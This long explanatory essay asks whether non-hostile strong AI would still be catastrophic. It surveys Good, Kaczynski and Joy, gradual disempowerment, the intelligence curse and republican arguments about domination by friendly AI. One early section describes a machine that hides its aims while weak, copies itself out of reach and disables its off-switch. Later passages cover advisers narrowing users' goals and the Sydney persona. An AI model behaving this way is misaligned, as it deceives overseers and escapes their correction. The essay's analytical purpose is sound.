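# Would strong AI be a catastrophe even if it were not hostile, and should it be built anyway?

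## What strong AI means and how the dispute began

Strong AI is a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, from proving theorems to running a company. Most researchers and companies now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have argued about the consequences of building it since at least the mid-twentieth century. Much of the argument concerns machines that might become hostile to their makers, but some writers hold that even machines that weren't hostile would be a catastrophe, because people would lose the power to run their own affairs. Their opponents reply that such machines will be built whatever anyone decides, that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that machines would be worthy successors to humanity.

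### The main terms

In the dispute over whether to build it, "strong AI" refers to what a machine can do, but philosophers also use the term in another sense. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, used it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program would thereby have a mind and understand things as people do. A machine could fall short of Searle's standard and still do every job a human mind can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note that chess programs pursue a goal very effectively and that we need not assume they are conscious to explain this. They conclude that objections like Searle's do not count against the possibility of AI.

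How much strong AI must be able to do is less settled. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that, under this definition, employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The distinction matters because some of the arguments depend only on strong AI. For example, a machine no cleverer than a good accountant could replace nearly all accountants if it were far cheaper and available in millions of copies. Other arguments depend on a machine whose reasoning no human could follow or check.

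An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future. In the second case, billions of people might be healthy and well fed but permanently unable to change how they are treated. Disempowerment is any loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if they stay comfortable and absolute if they can no longer meet basic needs. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and closes off a good future, so a person can accept that strong AI would leave people with less power and still deny that this would be a catastrophe.

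A system is "not hostile" if it neither wants to harm people nor schemes to take power from them. A machine that seizes power, by contrast, has aims that conflict with those of its makers, hides those aims while it is weak, and acts once it expects to win, perhaps by copying itself out of reach and disabling whatever could switch it off. People lose control against their will, and afterwards they could say when it happened. With a machine that is not hostile, there is no plot to discover. It does its work well, so people give it more, until they depend on decisions they can no longer make for themselves.

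"Aligned" can describe a system that does what its makers or users intend, or one that does what is good for people. A machine that carried out a dictator's orders would be aligned only in the first sense.

### Turing and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters have outlawed machinery for fear that it would supersede them.

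Turing called such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", as IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recounts, and expected them within the next millennium if they came at all. It is unclear how seriously he meant the line about control. *Irony with a Point*, an article on Turing's view of intelligent machines, places it in a discussion of whether building them would be sensible, and notes that he had in mind intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He did not explain in that line how machines would take control. Machines that never die and keep learning might do so by force, or people might simply come to rely on them.

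The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in a 1959 report (excerpted by Stafforini) that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

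Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, put the argument in its standard form. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
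3. Its successors could do the same, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it would follow only if each round of improvement made the next one easy enough. If every gain in intelligence took far more effort than the last, the machines would keep improving, but slowly.

Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, though an extract at Gizmodo includes it. Good was one of the first people to describe the danger, yet he also wanted the machine built soon, and he opened the same paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He was wrong about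 the timing. In a passage quoted at organism.earth, he judged that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

### Kaczynski's passage and Joy's essay

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the best-known early account of people losing control to machines that do not try to take it. He killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his manifesto under duress. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read a passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to people merging with machines. The book named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's acts murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning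 in this single passage".

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so that no human effort is necessary. Then either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control over them.

If the machines decide, Kaczynski argues, nobody can predict the result, and humanity is at their mercy. He expects power to pass to them gradually, and expressly denies that people would hand it over on purpose or that the machines would "willfully seize" it. As society grows more complicated and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because those decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot turn them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

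If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to hold it. Ordinary people might still control their own cars and computers, but the elite would control the large systems. Since nobody would need ordinary people's labour, they would be "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to reduce the birth rate until they died out. A kind-hearted elite would keep everyone fed, occupied with hobbies and treated for discontent. Kaczynski compares the people in this last case to domestic animals, because they might be happy but would certainly not be free.

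The drift argument is strong because it does not require anyone to be foolish or wicked. Each decision to delegate is reasonable when someone makes it. Kaczynski is less convincing when he concludes that people would be helpless because the systems they depend on are complex. Most people depend on power grids and central banks without understanding how they work, but governments can still dismiss the managers and change the rules. His argument requires that nobody would be competent to do even that with machines in charge, and he asserts this without showing it. He also does not explain why a broad public could not keep control through elections and courts, a possibility between no human control and control by a tiny elite.

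Joy showed the passage to friends. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted, surprised him with his answer. Hillis said that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He found the gradual pace reassuring, but in Kaczynski's view it makes the loss of control possible, because no single moment provokes resistance.

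Joy's fears were wider than Kaczynski's. He worried most about things that can copy themselves, whether robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines, and about small groups using knowledge alone to do enormous harm. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to succeed humanity. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. A reader can accept the drift argument without sharing Joy's fears about self-copying machines, or the reverse. Searle was in the hotel bar where Joy first heard Kurzweil's predictions, and objected that robots could not be conscious. That objection does not affect the question of dependence, because people can come to rely on a machine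 that is not conscious.

### De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, named the two camps Cosmists and Terrans. Cosmists want to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects, and Terrans want to prevent it. He was using these names by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview with him for an internet mailing list. His 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, which condenses his 2005 book, adds a third camp, the Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

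According to de Garis, the Cosmists have a quasi-religious motive. They see human lives as short and human concerns as petty beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and they believe humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to something higher. They also think nobody can stop the project, because curiosity is part of human nature, the artificial-brain industry will be too large to halt, and neither the Chinese nor the American military can risk letting the other get ahead. The Terrans fear that artilects would come to regard people as pests and exterminate them. They also argue that evolved machines so complex would be unpredictable, and they accuse the Cosmists of selfishness for risking the lives of people who want no part in the project.

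De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions late in this century. His evidence is thin, since he only extends a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He also reports that his audiences split about evenly, between 60/40 and 40/60, when he asks them to vote on building artilects despite the risk. People who attend such a talk are not a representative sample of the public, and de Garis asks only about machines that might "wipe out humanity", so the votes don't show what the same people would think of machines that were not hostile. The Terran complaint about selfishness would still apply to those machines, because their builders would still be imposing a risk on everyone else.

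### What each side assumes

People who believe that strong AI would be a catastrophe even without hostility rely on four premises:

1. Machines will do nearly all intellectual work better or more cheaply than people.
2. People and institutions will therefore hand that work to machines, including the making of decisions.
3. People who neither do the work nor make the decisions will lose the power to protect their own interests, even if the machines wish them no ill.
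4. The loss will be permanent, and bad enough to count as a catastrophe even for people who live in comfort.

Those who favour building it, or are resigned to it, start from one or more of these:

- Curiosity, profit and military rivalry will lead someone to build strong AI whatever any one group decides.
- The expected benefits are greater than the expected harm, or doing without strong AI is itself a danger to human survival, as Good believed.
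- Machines that surpassed humanity would be valuable in their own right, so that their taking its place would be no tragedy.

The warning depends on four premises and fails if any of them is false. The replies to it are independent of one another. For example, someone can think machine successors are a dreadful idea and still think strong AI is inevitable.

Strong AI could be both inevitable and catastrophic, because whether people will build it is a separate question from what would follow if they did. Calculating that an asteroid will certainly hit the Earth gives no reason to think the impact will be harmless. De Garis himself expects people to build artilects, and he expects a war over them that kills billions.

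Inevitability therefore does not answer the warning, but if nobody can prevent strong AI, people can only choose who builds it, how fast, and with what preparation. Anyone arguing against building it must also show that stopping is possible, and anyone arguing for building it needs a further reason, for instance that the world will be better off if responsible people get there first. It is also unclear what "inevitable" means here. De Garis writes that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it", but people could, at least in principle, choose not to.

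### Where AI stands in late 2026

People disagree about whether strong AI exists. The claim that it does became prominent in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Part of the trouble is the term "AGI", whose meaning "has slipped" since it left the technical literature, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

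The measurements are impressive but hard to interpret. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of general reasoning, tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions in words. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. The 37-point gap between the two setups is a reason not to rely on either figure alone. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can do nearly all intellectual work, because the benchmark tests skill at learning new environments.

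In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that a superintelligent system could be 12 to 18 months away. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, and no robots that came close to matching an eight-year-old at an unfamiliar task. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the source for the exchange and Turner's forecast, reports applause from scientists but no independent check of the proof, so it remains unconfirmed.

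The evidence Musk and LeCun cited does not settle the matter. A proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, is an achievement in one field, but strong AI requires competence in nearly all fields. LeCun's examples are mostly physical skills, and a machine could do the work of every lawyer and engineer without them. In his undated essay, Todd describes AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and judges that it clearly does not meet OpenAI's own definition.

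## The argument that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Kaczynski did not explain why a broad public could not keep control of its machines through elections and courts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that much later work starts from. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people largely because they cannot function without human work. If machines did that work better or more cheaply, these institutions could carry on while serving people less and less. As in Kaczynski's account, no machine has to seize power for this to happen.

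### The six claims

The argument has six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems came to depend less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
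4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a system that has begun to fail people can make the others fail them too.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up disempowered. In the extreme, they might be unable to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

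Kulveit and colleagues call a system, whether a machine or an institution, "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want. By this definition, an economy could be badly aligned even if every machine in it did exactly what its owner intended.

The most original part of the argument is the second claim's idea that institutions serve people because they need them. A shopper in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all benefit from providing it, and she can pay because she does useful work too. Nobody has to care about her. People rarely notice this arrangement because they have never lived without it. The claim is also hard to test, because no modern economy has run without human labour. The nearest comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue.

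### The economy

Competition gives firms reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers. Experts take years to train, while a firm can run as many copies of a capable AI as its computers allow. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and keep them safe, but few comparable rules apply to AI. People are reluctant to spend years learning a profession they expect AI to take over, and firms are reluctant to train them. Human skill therefore declines before AI can fully replace it, which makes replacing it more attractive.

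Firms might replace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of how firms combine people and machines, distinguishes two cases. In one, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, each firm is already all-human or all-machine, and an improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and drive out the human firms all at once. Under some conditions in the model, everyone stays employed even though machine-only firms are always active.

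People matter to the economy as buyers too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most households get that money from work. As machines take over the work, households will have less to spend relative to other buyers, and firms will have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually go into projects that serve no human purpose, such as vast computing facilities.

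### An example in which wages rise

Suppose machines raise a country's output twentyfold, the number of workers stays the same, and the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) falls from 60% to 5%. These figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 2,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 1,900 |

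Wages have risen by two-thirds, but their share of total income has fallen from 60% to 5%, so firms will mostly produce what owners and other firms want. If the state taxes all income at 30%, its revenue from wages rises from 18 to 30, while its total revenue rises from 30 to 600. The state used to get most of its revenue from wages, but losing all of that revenue now would reduce the total by only 5%.

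If prices have stayed the same, this is relative disempowerment. Workers live better than before but have much less say in what the economy does.

Absolute disempowerment becomes possible if necessities grow scarce. Suppose workers used to spend 12 of their 60 on housing and food. Machines now use so much of the same land and energy that the price of housing and food rises twentyfold, as fast as output. The same housing and food would then cost 240, but workers earn only 100, so they could not meet their basic needs. If machines made housing and food cheaper instead, the same wages would buy a comfortable life. The example leaves out income from shares or government payments, which many workers would also have.

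*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) produces this combination of rising wages and a falling labour share in a formal model. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can substitute AI for labour. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers the labour share. Wages still rise as long as the elasticity stays below a second, higher threshold, but they grow more slowly than output. The model's calibrated elasticity lies between the two thresholds.

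The rise in wages might not last. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

They also describe the US labour share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that an official US measure of it has fallen by about 19% from its 1960 peak, so the share may have begun falling long before strong AI.

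The labour share is only a rough guide to workers' power, because it doesn't measure how easily machines could replace them. A few hundred engineers whom no machine could replace might be able to stop the economy, even if they earned a tiny part of national income. Well-paid workers have little power if machines could replace them tomorrow.

### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to lose out to others, which limited how harmful an idea could become. If machines can invent, select and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could do great harm to people and still spread.

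Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

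People have good reasons to let machines into their culture. An AI companion has unlimited patience, and a person who refuses to use AI may find it harder to take part in the culture once everyone else uses it. Societies learned slowly to resist spam and online propaganda, and they will have less time if machines produce new kinds of persuasion every month. This is the least certain part of the argument, because it is hard to say what a culture that served people badly would look like, or who should judge.

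Governments need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as police and soldiers, and to write and apply the law. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might obey any order, and automated surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it began. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

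Governments would have strong incentives to automate anyway, because a country that relied on human soldiers and administrators might fall behind its rivals. But a state might automate some functions long before others. One that taxed only machines but had a human army would still have to care what its soldiers and their families thought.

### How a loss in one area weakens the others

One objection is that these systems can correct each other. If machines take people's jobs, for example, voters can make the government share out the profits. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this may only move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens would rely on payments from a state that no longer needs their work. They would have an income but less political power, because they could not threaten to strike or withhold their taxes if a later government cut the payments.

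The same can happen with culture. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI needs the power to decide what they may see and hear, and it could abuse that power. Giving voters more direct control over the government would guard against such abuse, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate voters.

Companies that profit from replacing people could make this worse by using their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, but on a larger scale. Each success would make them richer and better able to win the next dispute.

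None of this proves that every remedy will fail. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies outright would be less exposed to the next government's budget than citizens who lived on payments. But they would still need courts and police to protect their property, so owning shares would only reduce the problem.

### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more weight on the motives of governments and companies than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for instance by voting. Once machines bring in the money, the first reason disappears. They call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals, where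 rulers have little reason to build schools because they can get money from those resources instead.

Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to pump it, guard it and run the government. AI would keep improving and could do all of those jobs. Drago and Laine also answer the common objection that some jobs are safe because people prefer a human. Parents may want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

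Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement" inside companies, in which AI replaces the most junior staff first and then increasingly senior staff. They imagine a system that does the work of a junior employee faster and better for $10,000 a year. At first, most firms would hire fewer graduates. Layoffs would follow in a recession or after a bad quarter, then managers would lose their jobs, and eventually some boards might replace the chief executive too. Drago and Laine admit that the last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions and inertia could slow the whole process.

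Drago and Laine also argue that people without money would lose their chance to rise. Money cannot easily buy talent today, because talent is rare and hard to recognise, and the best people often care more about their work than their pay. Once a rich investor can buy any number of copies of a brilliant machine, a gifted outsider has nothing to offer that the investor needs. Whoever had capital when the machines arrived would keep the advantage, and generations later a family's standing might still depend on a relative having worked at OpenAI. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about humanity losing influence to machines and the systems they run. Drago and Laine describe a loss that could happen while some people still own and control everything, so their argument is partly about power held by a few.

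If rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies about as much as oil states rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had set in. Oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

They believe people can avoid this future by hardening the world against AI disasters, strengthening democratic institutions, and spreading AI widely, eventually as systems aligned to individual users. Drago has a stake in what people build because he co-founded Workshop Labs. He discusses the company's privacy-preserving approach in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

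### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

One possible reply is that AI aligned to individual users would solve the whole problem. If machines do what their users intend, everyone could have an adviser that reads every new law, notices when institutions begin to neglect people, and explains what to do about it. These advisers could also negotiate with one another on behalf of millions of people who could never have organised themselves. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists a version of this view among the reasons to worry less. Even Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing "AI delegates" to represent people's interests.

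Good advice would help people who are losing power because they don't notice it happening, but it would do less for people who have noticed and can't stop because of competition. For example, an adviser might tell a manager that replacing her staff will contribute, in a small way, to human disempowerment. She may believe it and still replace them, because otherwise a competitor will take her customers. To change her decision, the advisers would have to help rival firms, and rival countries, reach an agreement that each could trust the others to keep. They might manage this, since machines could make it easier to negotiate and to check compliance. But someone would also need the power to enforce the agreement, and an adviser cannot give workers back the power to strike once nobody needs their work.

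People might also come to depend on their AI advisers. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better. The board can still ignore the AI's advice, but it will soon learn not to. If it asks a second AI to check the first, it will depend on two AIs whose advice it cannot judge.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, raised a deeper difficulty two years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that AI could reduce people's control over their future even if it sought no power and did what people intended, because advice can change what people intend. They define a person's agency as the range of worthwhile goals that will be open to her in the future, and write its total at time *t* as

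F_t = f(g_1,t) + f(g_2,t) + … + f(g_k,t)

where each *g* is a goal open to her and *f* measures how much that goal would contribute to her well-being, including whether she could achieve it. A simple total would allow a large gain in one goal to make up for the complete loss of another, so they add a penalty for any action that makes a goal worse or harder to reach.

An AI that aims only to satisfy a person's intentions has no such penalty. It does well when she approves of its recommendations, and it may be easier to win her approval by narrowing what she wants than by solving harder problems for her. She might feel in control throughout, because people's sense of control is unreliable. In the paper's simulations, truthful and non-coercive AI systems drastically changed people's goals and values even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. But the simulations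 are very simple, and real people have friends, rivals and habits that might pull them back. The paper is a forerunner of *Gradual Disempowerment* because people in it lose control even though the machines are obedient, but the loss happens in individual minds rather than in institutions.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how a person could lose control to a system that only advises her, when its influence on her arises within the model rather than being fixed in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, points out that deferring to a machine is not always harmful. It becomes disempowering when, for example, it distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to make value judgements that are not authentically hers, which following a good doctor's advice does not do.

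Advisers would therefore be most useful early, while people still have enough economic and political power to act on a warning.

### From lost leverage to lost welfare

A government or company that stops needing people loses one reason to treat them well without gaining a reason to treat them badly. Looking after them would also be cheap. In the example above, doubling workers' incomes would take 5% of output. Even if the cost of housing and food rose to 240, the government could cover the gap between that and wages with 7% of output. In the old economy, doubling workers' incomes was impossible because it would have taken another 60, and everyone else earned only 40. A very rich society could keep everyone comfortable with a little goodwill or a little pressure from voters.

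Voters might well supply that pressure. Drago and Laine give two reasons why the powerful look after people, and the second is votes, which people keep even if their work is automated. Their own cases also show that rulers' choices matter. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and neither was a democracy, but by 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, used the money to benefit everyone.

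*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, overlooks this variety when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with the figures for Oman. Its practical advice is more persuasive. If governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens, citizens should get the tax into law before that happens. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the law, so citizens would have to make it hard to repeal.

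*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several redistributive policies in three situations: when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. The comparison can show how much a policy would reduce inequality, but not whether a government would want to adopt it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company through which the law could hold AI agents liable, argues that the returns from automation "will flow *somewhere*" and that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment will be political.

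Drago and Laine reply that rivalry could leave countries unable to afford even inexpensive generosity. A country that spent part of its AI revenue on its people might fall behind one that spent everything on more machines. This worry is serious if countries are close to war, but much less so if they are secure enough to give up a few per cent of their output. The argument that people would lose their welfare is therefore incomplete. It shows that their comfort would depend on politics and goodwill more than it does today, but not that these would fail.

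Kulveit and colleagues think that even people who lived comfortably would suffer an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources towards its own ends. Someone who agrees can call this outcome a catastrophe without showing that anyone would go hungry.

### From competition to permanence

Competition can explain why people would hand decisions to machines, but not why they could never take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from having no realistic way of ever regaining it, and permanent disempowerment requires both. Dependence on machines does not necessarily lead to either.

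Lost skills and rivalry between countries might both prevent people from regaining control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which people delegate decisions because machines are more efficient, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually cannot resist. Lost skills alone are a weak barrier, because people can relearn them, and an obedient machine could teach them well. Rivalry is a stronger barrier, because a country that went back to human decisions alone might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. For this reason Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such limits cost, the more firms and governments will try to get around them. That pressure would last only as long as the rivalry, which countries might agree to end.

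The main academic criticism is that the argument overlooks resistance from the people affected. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as developing by its own logic while society merely adjusts to it. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline. In his view, people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, vote, strike or sabotage, and might do so long before strong AI arrived. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

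Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an account of resistance, but he overstates the case a little. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that pressure from each system would make it hard for people to use the others to defend themselves. It also says that intervention is still possible. Conflict would not necessarily help, because although a frightened public might win strict limits on AI, the government might also take fright and automate its police faster. Jedlička claims only that there are more possible futures than these accounts allow, including sudden and violent ones.

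Much would then depend on whether protesters still had something to bargain with. A government that needs human soldiers and taxpayers has to compromise with a large enough movement, even late in the process. Once it has automated its army, its police and most of its economy, it no longer has to, and the loss could become permanent.

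## The argument that even friendly or obedient AI leaves people in another's power

A government that no longer needed its citizens might still treat them well. Some philosophers think that would not be enough, because people are not free if their good treatment lasts only as long as someone more powerful allows. Their argument is a dilemma that starts from a superintelligence. It does not depend, as gradual disempowerment does, on years of competition wearing institutions down.

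A superintelligence would either act on its own judgement, leaving everyone at its mercy however kind it was, or obey someone, leaving everyone else at the mercy of whoever gave the orders. A real system might obey in some matters and judge for itself in others, and people would then face some of each danger.

### Pettit's account of domination

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who took this prospect seriously tried to make sure the machines would be kind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they missed what was wrong with it, which is that even a pet with a very kind owner runs and plays only when the owner permits.

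Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republican political philosophy. On a more familiar view, known as negative liberty, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Pettit also requires that nobody be able to stop her whenever they like. He compares a person without this protection to a horse whose rider lets it wander but can pull the reins at any time.

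In Pettit's 1997 account, one person dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. She has the capacity to interfere with him.
2. She can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that he is otherwise in a position to make.

Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of what the people affected want and think. It need not be random or cruel. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but in a working democracy voters can change the tax and courts can strike it down, so Pettit would not count it as domination. A manager who can sack a worker on a whim dominates him even if she never sacks anyone.

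Pettit's wording in 1996 was slightly different. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, he wrote of a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". He proposed "antipower" as the remedy, meaning that people can exercise power in return over the individuals and institutions that govern their lives.

### Why benevolence does not help

Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator, because their freedom depends on his permission, which he could withdraw at any time. He applies the same argument to a friendly superintelligence, which would presumably interfere with people only for their own good.

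The machine might consult people first, letting them decide what they want and then working out the most efficient way to achieve it. Sparrow agrees that people can often use AI as a tool in this way, but he thinks consultation is only half of what freedom requires. Power must be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to justify themselves in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens can stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can ultimately keep a government in check because they can overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, even if it listened to every complaint.

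The people Sparrow criticises already believe that last claim, so he does not have to prove it to them. They worry about making superintelligence friendly because they expect it to defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Someone who thinks people could always switch the machine off has less reason to worry about either domination or whether the machine is friendly.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine could still harm people if it wanted to, even though it would not. He thinks this is enough to leave them unfree, because domination depends on what the powerful can do rather than what they want to do.

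Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are rich and others poor, because none of them can interfere with the others at will. People could not face a superintelligence in this way. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. Sparrow expects many women and employees to recognise the experience.

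The eyeball test is less reliable for people's relationships with machines than for their relationships with each other. It assumes that people judge their relationships accurately enough that those who feel at ease are usually secure. A superintelligence could be so good at putting people at ease that everyone passed the test without being any safer. Passing would therefore prove very little, though failing would still be evidence of domination.

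### Could designers guarantee friendliness?

Designers might try to build a machine that was certain never to want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican intuitions about liberty "to their limits", but he thinks a guarantee about what the machine wants would not reduce its power. To keep people free, the design would have to make it impossible for the machine ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine limited in this way would count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent.

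Sparrow's doubt about agency is the weakest part of his reply. Replying to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. A machine could presumably lack the desire to harm people and still be highly intelligent.

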